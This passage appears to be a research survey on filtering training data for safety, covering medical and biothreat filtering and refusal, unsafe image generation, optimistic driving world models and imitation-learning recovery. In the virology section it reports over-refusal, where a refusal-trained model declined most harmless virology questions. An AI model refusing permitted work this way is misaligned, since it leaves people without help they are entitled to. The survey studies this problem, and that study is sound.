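Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for the effect of filtering to be measurable, so the researchers removed medicine instead and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and viruses as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

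The study compared document filtering, which removes a whole page when a classifier judges it medical, with token filtering, which works on individual tokens. Token filtering might take a sentence about cholera out of a news story about a city's water supply and leave the rest. The study tested two versions of token filtering: loss masking, which leaves the medical tokens in the model's input, and removal, which replaces each one with a blank marker so the model never reads the original.

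About 77% of the pages contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier flagged 18% of pages, and only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Document filtering therefore left a lot of medical text in the collection and removed a lot of non-medical text.

The researchers measured the effect as a compute slowdown, C_f / C_b, where C_f is the compute used to train the filtered model and C_b is the smaller amount that would train an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. Training compute here grows roughly with the square of model size, because larger models also train on more text. By that rough calculation, token removal left the model predicting medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and document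 filtering about as well as one with 330 million. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine. Their answers to common health questions were often nonsense. One answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning, and another defined Covid as a lack of heat. A model will answer questions about subjects it has no knowledge of, so developers still have to train it to refuse.

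Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reused this design in *DETER* with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, and their results make the advantage of token filtering look less certain. They measured how much each filter raised a model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions. In the largest model, with each method filtering 20% of the tokens, document filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medicine and 0.44 on biology, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering suppressed medicine more than twice as strongly, but the damage to biology grew in proportion. This comparison uses one cut-off for each method, whereas Rathi and Radford tried many and found that token filtering did less damage to biology for the same loss on medical text.

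### The refusal test

To test refusal, Rathi and Radford used health questions as a stand-in for dangerous requests. They started with four versions of their largest model, all already trained as chatbots: one unfiltered, one with document filtering, one with loss masking and one with token removal. They trained these versions further on health questions that the public commonly searches for, each answered with a one-sentence refusal, and on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with normal answers.

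They then gave each model new questions from both sources, and a Claude model judged whether each response was a refusal. Refusing a health question counted as correct, while refusing an Alpaca instruction counted as refusing a harmless question. The researchers had already removed medical questions from Alpaca. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but it did not refuse Alpaca instructions notably more often. The loss-masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model learned the task badly, refusing harmless instructions almost as often as health questions.

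Some of that failure came from the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few harmless instructions and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one on health questions. The token-removal model again did much better.

Surprisingly, a model pretrained without medicine refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model after the same modest amount of refusal training. The unfiltered model must therefore have still been answering at least half of the questions after training meant to stop it. The experiment doesn't show that the advantage would last through the much longer safety training that a commercial model receives.

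### Why a subject may be easier to spot than an insult

Rathi and Radford think their models learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. After token removal, the model has rarely seen a word such as "botulism", and that unfamiliarity is enough to trigger a refusal. Toxic text gives no such signal, because most insults consist of ordinary words that a filtered model has read many times in harmless sentences, and it is the combination of words that makes them insulting.

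They tested part of this explanation with probes. The probes separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the small gap shrank as the models grew. The researchers then trained probes on 61-million-parameter models to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers, both of which the filter had targeted. Probes on the token-filtered models did substantially worse than probes on the unfiltered and document-filtered ones. This would be expected if the token-filtered models represent all medical text alike, as unfamiliar.

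The explanation also fits the order of the refusal results. Document filtering leaves many medical words in pages about other things, and loss masking keeps all of them in the model's input, so both methods leave the words less unfamiliar to the model.

Recognizing a subject may take less exposure than judging tone or intent, but this is still an inference, because the toxicity and medical experiments used different models, filters and measures. A direct test would remove a subject from one model's pretraining data and toxic text from another's, give both models the same refusal training, and compare their mistakes.

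If the explanation is right, the model may also refuse harmless questions about unfamiliar subjects, such as an obscure craft, and answer dangerous questions phrased in everyday words. Testing with general instructions like Alpaca's would rarely reveal the first problem. Some of the health questions used everyday words, such as one about dry lips, but Rathi and Radford did not report refusals by wording.

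When a model refuses a harmful request on a topic removed from its pretraining, the refusal is closer to "I don't know" than to "I shouldn't help with that". In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse for both reasons, in different orders. Models that first learned to refuse unsafe requests did so at high rates, but they lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Models that first learned to admit ignorance kept their general ability and still refused unsafe requests. The two kinds of refusal can evidently interfere with each other, which is a risk for a developer who wants a filtered model to have both.

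### Harmless questions close to dangerous ones

A developer who removes text on biological weapons will usually want the model to keep helping virology students. Rathi and Radford's refusal test can't show whether it would, because their harmless questions were general instructions, far from medicine. Harmless questions about biology would have been the nearest equivalent to a virology student's questions.

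In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tested whether models could refuse hazardous biology questions but still answer ordinary virology questions, though their models had ordinary, unfiltered pretraining. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to refuse the hazardous questions. It then refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. They trained another version on the same refusals and also on answers to the hazardous questions, with a special marker in the input whenever the model was to answer. Without the marker, this version refused 33 of the same 166 virology questions.

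To find out whether knowledge made the difference, Lee and colleagues varied the share of hazardous questions that came with a correct answer in training, from 30% to 100%. They scored each resulting model for selectivity:

selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused).

A model that refuses 90% of the hazardous questions and 18% of the harmless ones has a selectivity of 0.8, and one that refuses both at the same rate has a selectivity of 0. Across 24 runs, selectivity tended to rise with the accuracy the model retained on hazardous questions when the marker was present (rank correlation 0.54, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

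This is the best evidence here for the original worry, because the researchers set the share of correct answers themselves. But besides reducing knowledge, wrong answers in training may teach the model that hazardous questions have no consistent answers, which could also blur its refusals. Knowledge alone wasn't enough. The original model already answered 79% of a standard set of hazardous biology questions correctly, but after plain refusal training it still refused more than half of the virology questions. Practising the answers and the refusals on the same questions did help.

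The medical and virology results are therefore compatible. A model seems to need little knowledge of a subject to learn to refuse it entirely, but it seems to need more to learn to refuse only the dangerous part. Running Lee and colleagues' virology test on a model with filtered pretraining would show how much more.

### When the removed material comes back in the prompt

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, nearly four times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest. They built a list of specialist terms from about 24,000 scientific documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main pretraining collection and 9% of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end. A milder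 filter passed the flagged documents in the final collection to a trained classifier, which kept nearly half of them. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

The researchers saw no overall loss of general ability outside biology on exam questions in 53 subjects, a test of physical common sense and two tests of following a passage or situation. But they warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

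The public test of hazardous biology is easy to game, since choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a separate test they scored each answer without showing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this separate test. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added only after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

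However, the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it. With help from a Claude model, the researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activations. It did stop the models from answering these questions, even with the abstract in the prompt.

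None of these models had instruction training, so the experiment can't show whether they would have refused. It does show that lack of knowledge and refusal protect against different things. If a user pastes in a dangerous document, the filtered model's lack of knowledge no longer helps, and safety depends on whether the model recognises what it is reading. An agent that searches the web can also come across such a document without anyone intending it.

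### Unsafe images from safe parts

Filtering can also fail even when neither the training data nor the prompt contains dangerous material. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, including violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them likely to produce unsafe images, and used a classifier to count the unsafe results.

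| Training images | Share of outputs judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images, 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| Synthetic images, 1.2% unsafe (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| Synthetic images, filtered by one classifier | 16.6% |
| Synthetic images, filtered by four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real web images, filtered by one classifier | 23.1% |

Filtering barely reduced image quality. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, the version filtered by one classifier scored 28.1 and the original scored 27.9. Measures of how well the images matched their prompts and how much people would like them also barely changed. But these measures cover ordinary pictures, and none tests whether a model has become worse at recognising danger.

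With the strictest filter, which discarded 14.7% of the images that the first classifier had passed, the generator still produced unsafe images about one time in seven. Missed images are an unlikely cause, because only 1% of the images that passed the first classifier were flagged by most of the other three. The researchers conclude that the generator can combine elements of individually safe images into unsafe scenes, as it might with a knife, a frightened face and a dark street. They inferred this by ruling out alternatives and did not trace particular unsafe images to their parts. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained to suppress unsafe meanings lowered the rate of unsafe images from 16.6% to 9.6% for the generator trained on images filtered by one classifier.

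Nudity and sexual content became more common in generated images as their share of the training data rose, while hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend. The researchers suggest that a generator needs examples to draw something with a specific appearance, but that context determines whether a scene is humiliating. This distinction resembles the one between a subject and a tone, although it concerns what a model can produce, not what it can recognise.

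The experiment also separated the amount of unsafe material from its proportion, which the 4chan experiment on text could not do. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2% unsafe outputs in a collection of 1 million and 20.6% in a collection of 7.9 million, with the amount of training held fixed. If recognition also depends on proportion, enlarging a thoroughly filtered collection won't make up for the filtering, even though more bad examples slip through.

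### Refusal in agents

When Rathi and Radford started filtering only after 40% of training, the effect was about ten times weaker. If a developer pretrains an agent normally and screens only its trajectories, the agent will already be familiar with dangerous subjects, so there is no reason to expect it to learn refusal as easily as the token-removal model did.

For many agents, refusing a whole subject would also defeat their purpose. A security agent may scan a company's network with the company's permission, but the same commands without permission are the start of an attack. The agent therefore has to judge from the situation whether it has permission. This is closer to judging intent than to recognising a subject, and the virology results suggest that removing the dangerous episodes from training would make it harder to teach. An agent that doesn't refuse may act despite its ignorance,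 as the chatbots did when they explained botulism, but its commands would change a real system.

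## Predicting accidents with world models trained on safe outcomes

An agent that recognises a dangerous situation also has to predict where it leads. Most of the evidence on prediction comes from driving, where recordings contain very few crashes even before filtering, because accidents are rare, nobody can safely stage many of them on public roads, and the drivers who record the data usually brake in time. The recordings therefore resemble filtered data, since they show dangerous moments but almost never the crashes that could have followed.

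### How a planner uses a world model

A driving world model takes a camera image and a planned path, a short list of the car's future positions, and generates a video of what the camera would record along that path. Many of these models use diffusion. In training, the developer adds random noise to a recorded video, and the network learns to recover the original from the noisy version, the first image and the path the car took. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a new image and path. It generates a continuation that resembles its training videos, without calculating momentum or contact between cars.

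A planner can use these videos to choose between actions. It proposes several paths, generates a video for each, scores the videos and picks the path with the highest score. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses this scoring rule:

R = S · (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

All terms lie between 0 and 1. Detection software finds the other road users in the generated video and estimates their distance from the car. S is 1 if none of them comes within half a metre. Otherwise S is at most 0.5, and it is lower if the contact happens earlier. T falls if another road user comes within a metre, P measures progress and C measures comfort.

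In one test scene, a pedestrian dummy crossed the road in front of a van. The researchers' model generated a video in which the van came within half a metre of the dummy by the fifth of 25 frames, so driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98. Vista, an earlier driving world model, generated a video in which this did not happen. With that video, driving on scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59, so the planner would have driven on.

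P rewards slowing down only if the world model predicts a conflict when the car carries on as before, and otherwise rewards forward movement. If an optimistic model misses a conflict, this planner therefore avoids the penalty for driving on and is also rewarded for speed.

### Half a second before a crash

The Wisconsin researchers compared two existing driving world models, Vista and GEM, with their own, which they call a neutral world model. They trained theirs on 7,700 clips of routine city driving and 7,939 clips from a collection of dashcam accident videos, 6,194 of which showed a crash. They repeated clips of turning cars to balance the manoeuvres, after which crashes made up 41% of the training samples.

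For the main test, the researchers took 100 accident videos in which the car carrying the camera crashed. They started each prediction about 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before the impact and gave the models one image and the path the car took. The models had to predict how other road users would move. The researchers then watched each generated video, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled, and recorded whether it showed a collision. They ran the same check on clips without a collision.

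| Clips | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real crashes, from 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| 50 uneventful clips from the accident videos | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 clips of routine city driving | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

Vista and GEM predicted more of the crashes when they started closer to the impact, but they predicted few from any of the four starting points. The neutral model predicted crashes in only 8% of uneventful clips with the same dashcam look, so its better record did not come from predicting crashes everywhere. Its videos of routine driving also resembled real ones about as closely as the other models' videos did, or more closely.

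The samples are small, but the difference between 12% and 86% of 100 scenes is far too large to be chance. The false-collision rate is less certain because it comes from 4 clips out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Each model generated only one video per scene, and another random start might have produced a different ending.

The researchers sorted the videos without a crash by why no crash occurred. For both Vista and GEM, the most common reason was that the camera car left its given path, for example by stopping in time. In other videos, the two cars moved at the same speed and the gap never closed, or the scene froze. These two kinds of ending accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes. In the remaining failures, the other road user changed course or vanished. In one real drive, a van crossed in front of the camera car, and the drive ended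 in a side collision. In Vista's video of the scene, the van disappeared, while in GEM's, the camera car stopped.

For a planner, the worst of these errors may be a car that leaves its path. If the planner tests a path on which the car keeps going, but the world model generates a video in which the car brakes, the video gets a good score and the planner carries out that path.

World models that predict which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied, instead of generating video, make similar errors. Given a path aimed at a pedestrian, such a model may predict that the pedestrian vanishes, and given a path onto a lawn, it may predict that the grass turns to asphalt. In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this "optimistic bias" and attribute it mainly to the lack of failures in the recordings.

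### Choosing the safer of two paths

Better predictions helped a planner choose between paths. The Wisconsin researchers took 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives that scores a planned path from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort. Two driving policies had each proposed a path for every scene. The researchers kept only scenes in which one path scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2, with each policy having proposed the better path in half of them. They then had each world model choose between the two paths.

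Choosing paths with Vista's videos scored 0.637, and using the neutral model's videos scored 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959, and choosing at random would have scored between 0.48 and 0.58. These scores imply that Vista's videos led to the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and the neutral model's in roughly 77% to 82%. Since the researchers picked scenes with one very good and one very bad option, the gain on ordinary scenes would be much smaller.

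They also staged six trials on a controlled route, in which someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a van. A human drove the van at about 2 to 4 metres per second and braked for the dummy. The researchers took five moments from before the dummy began to cross and five from after in each trial, and had each model choose between driving on and braking. They counted the driver's action as correct.

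Before the crossing, Vista chose correctly at all 30 moments and the neutral model at 27. In all three of its errors, the neutral model braked slightly early, at the last moment before the dummy moved. Once the dummy was crossing, the neutral model chose to brake at all 30 moments and Vista at only 9. Vista's videos tended to show the dummy staying the same distance ahead, however far the van drove.

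The 60 moments come from six crossings, and moments from the same crossing look alike, so the evidence is closer to six observations than to 60. The models never controlled the van. The neutral model took about 23 seconds to generate one video, which is far too slow for a car approaching a pedestrian.

### How much of the difference comes from the training data

The Wisconsin comparison can't isolate the effect of the accident videos, because the researchers did not test a version of their model trained without those videos. The neutral model also differs from Vista and GEM in other ways. Ordinary training weights every part of the image equally, so the background dominates, but the researchers gave extra weight to the areas around other road users. They also trained the model on different videos from the same accident collection as the test scenes, so it had the advantage of familiar footage.

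The path may have given the neutral model a further clue. Each model received the path as four positions, and the frame timing suggests that all four came from after the impact in the half-second test, so they might show a sudden stop or swerve. The neutral model had trained on many paths from crashes and may have learned to associate such movements with crashes. That would not help it in the pedestrian trials, where the van never hit anything.

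A similar project separates the effect of the data from that of the rest of the model more clearly. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) trained a driving world model on 4 million clips of online driving video, 85,000 clips of careful driving with recorded paths, and 88,000 clips from CARLA, a driving simulator. About half of the simulated clips were hazardous. In these, a competent driving program drove for one second, then another program took over for four seconds and swerved, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and accelerated towards the car ahead.

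Yang and colleagues also trained a version without the simulated clips. They used both versions and Vista to choose between two driving policies in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one policy succeeded and the other failed. In this test, the driving score runs from 0 to 100.

| How the path was chosen | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Always the same policy | 47.7 or 47.2 |
| Vista | 59.2 |
| Average of the two policies | 66.8 |
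| ReSim without simulated clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always the better path | 94.2 |

The simulated clips account for 4.4 points of ReSim's 14.9-point lead over Vista. The other 10.5 points come from differences such as the underlying video generator and the method of scoring the videos. The Wisconsin gap may have a similar mixture of causes. Vista did worse here than averaging the two policies, so a planner that relies on an optimistic world model may do worse than one that uses no world model.

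Even the 4.4-point gain may not come from the hazardous clips. Removing the simulated clips also removed the careful driving that made up half of them, and it halved the amount of video with recorded paths. The gain might therefore come partly from more practice at following a given path. On 540 ordinary drives from a collection that ReSim had not trained on, the full version followed the path more closely than the version without simulated clips, with an error of 0.86 against 1.18 (real video scored 0.58). Since those drives were not dangerous, the simulated clips evidently taught the model more than what a crash looks like.

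A model may miss some crashes for reasons unrelated to its training data. A single image doesn't show how fast another car is moving, and two seconds before a crash that car may still be out of sight. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem. Developers often take a recorded drive and use a world model to predict what would have happened if the car had, for example, accelerated. The model receives only the new path and the video up to the point of change. If a red car came out of a side street a moment later in the recording, the model has no information about it.

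Zhang and colleagues ran the same simulated world twice, once with each action, to get the true outcome. Predictions from two world models did not match it. The same models, unchanged, recovered much more of the missing event when they were also given what the recording showed after the point of change, shifted to the new camera position. A developer who builds practice scenes by altering recorded drives could therefore lose hazards even with a model trained on many crashes. This matters less in the half-second test, where the conflict is usually already visible.

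A world model can also err in the opposite direction, by predicting crashes that don't happen. The uneventful clips in the Wisconsin test came from early in the accident videos, before anything abnormal happened. A model that predicted a crash whenever two cars came close would do well on both these clips and the real crashes. Near misses would show whether it could tell a close call from a crash, but the study didn't test them separately. The neutral model may have learned little about near misses, because most of the dangerous scenes in its training came from a collection of accidents, where near misses are as scarce as crashes are in ordinary recordings.

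*Breaking survivorship bias* aims for videos that reflect the real risk in a scene. A stricter test would generate many videos of each dangerous situation and compare the share that end in a crash with the real crash rate. If one close approach in 20 ends in a crash, a good model should show a crash in about 5% of its videos. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that world models should represent the most likely future and also credible futures that would change whether an action is acceptable or recoverable. A planner that looked at only one video would usually miss the crash, even if the model were accurate.

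### Training an agent inside an optimistic model

An optimistic world model does more lasting damage to an agent trained inside it with reinforcement learning, because the error becomes part of the policy and remains after the developer replaces the model.

Take again an agent that is deciding whether to enter a tight gap in traffic, and suppose that it earns 1 point for getting through and loses 20 for a crash. If the predicted probability of a crash is q, the average reward for trying is

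(1 − q) · 1 − q · 20 = 1 − 21q.

At a true crash rate of 30%, trying the gap earns −5.3 on average, so the agent should learn to wait. But if the world model shows only 9% of the crashes that would happen, as Vista did in the half-second test, the agent sees a crash in 2.7% of its attempts and earns +0.43 on average, so training makes it more likely to try the gap. The agent learns to accept true crash risks of up to about 53% with this model, compared with about 5% with an accurate one.

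Reinforcement learning also reinforces actions that score well, whether or not the prediction behind the score is right. Yu notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a world model predicts too optimistically. Recordings of careful drivers contain few reckless manoeuvres, so a world model trained on them is probably least reliable for the manoeuvres it scores too highly. The agent then spends more of its practice on those manoeuvres.

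Yan and colleagues measure the effect most directly. Their world model divides the space around the car into blocks 40 centimetres wide and predicts which blocks will be occupied over the next three seconds. To create failures, they took safe recordings and changed the car's path so that it ran into another vehicle, a wall or the edge of the road. They then shifted the recorded scene to show what would have surrounded the car on the new path. They trained a driving agent by having it propose paths, predicting the result of each with the world model, and updating the agent's policy with a reward based on the prediction. The penalty for a collision was 20, and the reward for progress was 1.

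The supplement to the published version, *AD-R1* (2026), reports results for different shares of synthetic failures in the world model's training samples. The danger-zone score measures how well the predicted blocks match the true ones close to the car's path. The last column is the agent's driving score on NAVSIM after training inside that world model.

| Synthetic failures in the world model's training | Danger-zone score | Agent's driving score |
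|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 85.3 |
| 10% | 38.1 | 88.2 |
| 20% | 45.9 | 89.8 |
| 50% | 46.1 | 87.4 |

What appears to be the same agent scored 88.1 before any of this training. Practising in the world model trained without failures therefore lowered its score by 2.8 points, while practising in the one trained on 20% failures raised it by 1.7. Because the method otherwise stayed the same, this is better evidence about training data than the comparisons with Vista.

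The driving score is weaker evidence about crashes because it also measures progress and comfort. The supplement gives collision rates for the original agent (1.8%) and the one trained with 20% failures (1.6%), but not for the agent trained in the optimistic model. That agent may have become jerky or slow without crashing more.

A second experiment in the supplement suggests that missing crash penalties were only part of the problem. When Yan and colleagues kept the world model trained with 20% failures but removed all the safety penalties from the reward, the agent scored 88.5, still better than the 85.3 it scored with the optimistic world model. The optimistic model must therefore have misled the agent in other ways too. Its predictions of the whole scene on unsafe paths were about half as accurate as those of the model trained with failures (a score of 21 against 40), and the rewards for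 comfort and progress also depended on those predictions.

The drop at 50% shows that synthetic failures have a downside. The world model predicted danger about as well as it did with 20%, but it represented the whole scene slightly less accurately. According to the supplement, this was because the synthetic crashes had simplified physics.

Developers can avoid the problem by training agents outside a learned world model. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning in detailed three-dimensional reconstructions of real places. They report that in closed-loop tests, where the policy's actions affect what it sees next, it had about a third the collision rate of policies trained by imitation. A wall in a reconstruction cannot turn into open road, though developers must still decide how other drivers will behave.

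A policy can also be too optimistic because of how it chooses actions, even if nobody has filtered its training data. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested models that learned from whole trajectories and then chose actions aimed at the highest possible score. In the CARLA driving simulator, they succeeded less often than plain behaviour cloning, probably because of unnecessary collisions. A model that aims for the best outcome can rely on occasions when a gap happened to open or another driver gave way, and treat that luck as a result of the action. Training only on successful trajectories can cause the same mistake, because it leaves out the times when the same action failed.

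### Filtering the world model's data or its output

In all these experiments, crashes were missing from the world model's own training data. A developer could instead train an accurate world model and then filter the experience it generates for the agent. The two kinds of filtering can lead to similar mistakes, but the second is easier to detect and repair.

Suppose the agent tries the gap with a 30% crash rate 100 times in an accurate world model. If the filter removes the 30 crashes, only the 70 attempts that earned 1 point each remain, and the agent learns that trying the gap always succeeds. This error is worse than the one from the optimistic model, which still predicted some crashes. If the developer keeps all 100 attempts, or at least their scores, the agent receives an average of −5.3 points and learns to wait.

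After filtering the output, the developer still has the removed episodes and can see that 30 of 100 attempts failed. They could use this count to correct the reward for the remaining attempts without showing the agent a crash. If the world model never learned to predict the crashes, the developer has no such count.

The two filters can also hide each other's effects. An output filter that looks for crashes will find few in the videos of an optimistic world model, because the model has already replaced most of them with safe endings. The filter's low removal rate would then make the agent look safe. To check whether it is, the developer could run the world model on recorded accidents, as the Wisconsin researchers did, before trusting anything it generates.

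A filter can also work while the agent is acting, without removing any training data. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) uses a fixed world model to predict the results of candidate plans, and a separate classifier raises an alarm when a predicted result looks too risky. The researchers trained the classifier on the world model's predictions instead of real observations, because predictions drift from reality over several steps. This might partly compensate for an optimistic world model if its predictions still contain some trace of the danger, but the classifier would probably have little to detect if a pedestrian disappeared from the prediction altogether.

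No published study seems to have filtered hazards out of generated worlds or experience and then tested the trained agent on hazards. *AD-R1* comes closest, but it varied what the world model learned and did not filter the agent's training experience. *Breaking survivorship bias* used its model only to choose between finished paths, and Yang and colleagues leave training agents inside ReSim to future work.

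The driving results may carry over only partly to agents that use software. A world model that predicts a terminal's output could develop the same bias if its developers discarded logs of sessions that ended in data loss. But if it began as a language model, it might still predict data loss because of the ordinary writing in its pretraining data.

A direct test could start with a world model that predicts accidents at realistic rates. One agent would train on everything the model generates, a second on the same experience without the episodes that ended badly, and a third without any dangerous episodes. Researchers would then test all three on hazards in an independent simulator, since a test inside the same world model would repeat its mistakes. All three would need the same amount of practice, because a filtered agent might do worse just from training on fewer episodes.

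## Recovering from mistakes in imitation learning and robotics

Even an agent that predicts danger well will make mistakes and need to recover from them. Much of the evidence on how agents learn to recover comes from robots that copy human demonstrations. People often record these demonstrations by operating the robot remotely, and most show the task going well. *Recova* (2026), which presents a system for teaching robots to recover, reports that most training data for general-purpose robot models consists of successful trajectories from standard starting positions. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

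### How a small error grows

Suppose a policy learns to steer by behaviour cloning from an expert who always keeps to the middle of the road. The policy copies the expert slightly imperfectly, and after a few seconds the car is half a metre too far to the right. The expert was never there, so the recordings contain no example of steering back, and the policy may steer badly. In what researchers call compounding error, bad steering then takes the car further out, to positions even less like the training data.

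Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated this in two video games. In the first, they trained a simple controller to steer a kart around a track floating in space, using game images and a human expert's steering. The controller kept falling off, and recording more of the expert's laps did not help because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to get back from the edge.

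In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The cloned controller often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no example of getting unstuck. Nobody had filtered these recordings, but the experts never got into that kind of trouble, so the data had the same gap as if every episode containing a mistake had been removed.

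### What compounding error can cost

Ross and Bagnell had calculated how bad this can get in an earlier paper. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step that a kart spends off the track. Let ε be the policy's average chance of choosing a different action from the expert, in the states that the expert visits. Then

cost of the cloned policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

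With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10, out of a possible 100. The policy makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per run, and in the worst case it never recovers from a mistake and incurs the full cost of every later step. If all the mistakes happen on the first step, each adds 100, so the average extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If they are spread evenly over the run, it is about 5. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

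The bound is much lower if mistakes are cheap to repair and the policy also acts well in the states that it reaches by itself. Let Q(s, a) be the total cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert finish the task. Ross and colleagues define u as a limit on how much one wrong action can add:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, expert's action) ≤ u, for every action a and every state s that the policy reaches.

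If the expert hands control to the policy one step at a time, each handover adds one step on which the policy may err. The average probability of an error is ε, and each error adds at most u to the total cost, so the extra cost after T handovers is at most uTε. With u = 1, this bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the cloning bound.

But if a robot knocks a glass off a table, even the expert can't repair the mistake. If every remaining step then counts as a failure, u is close to T and the bound goes back up to 10. Learning to recover therefore helps only with mistakes that can be repaired.

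The two bounds also define ε over different states. For cloning, ε is the error rate in the expert's states, which a developer can measure from the recordings. For the lower bound, it is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and training only on the expert's recordings does not ensure that this rate is low.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to reduce the error rate in the policy's own states. It works as follows:

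1. The expert performs the task, and the developer records each state and the action the expert took there.
2. The developer trains a policy to copy those actions.
3. The policy performs the task, mistakes included, and the developer records every state it reaches.
4. The expert gives the action that it would have taken in each of those states.
5. The developer adds these states and expert actions to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and goes back to step 3.

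After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation. Ross and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than uTε plus an amount that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected.

DAgger keeps the bad state and replaces the bad action with a good one. A filter that drops the whole failed episode also removes the state, although only the action was worth removing.

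In the kart game, DAgger collected one lap of data per round. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. With an earlier method that blended the policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger's controller covered an average of 2,980 units in levels about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

It covered slightly more, 3,030, when the expert chose half the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert's help, the early controllers filled the data with examples of Mario stuck in one place. So useful failures can become repetitive, and removing some of them may do no harm.

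DAgger has to let a partly trained policy act to find out where it goes wrong. This is harmless in a video game but may be dangerous near a person. The expert also has to keep giving advice. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into an undesirable state.

### When flawless demonstrations are enough

Later theory showed that the T²ε bound can be too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard training loss for language models, which penalises a policy heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. They compared whole trajectories of the policy and the expert instead of adding up errors step by step. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the lost reward is at most about

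R · log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest total reward in an episode, |Π| is the number of policies that the learner can choose between, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. For example, with R = 1, log|Π| = 10 and 1,000 demonstrations, the loss is about 0.01, leaving out a constant factor, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If the agent can earn reward at every step, R grows with the length of the task, so the loss grows in proportion to T and not to T².

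Foster and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations a policy needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. They also proved that methods such as DAgger can't improve on this in general without further assumptions. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between the cloned policy and the expert did not widen as the task got longer. These results don't contradict the older bound, which takes the error rate as given.

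The result requires a single policy for all time steps and an expert whose behaviour the learner can represent. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return. Where the conditions hold, having only flawless demonstrations is less of a handicap, because a policy that rarely leaves the expert's path rarely needs to recover. The theory does not guarantee how the policy will behave once it leaves that path.

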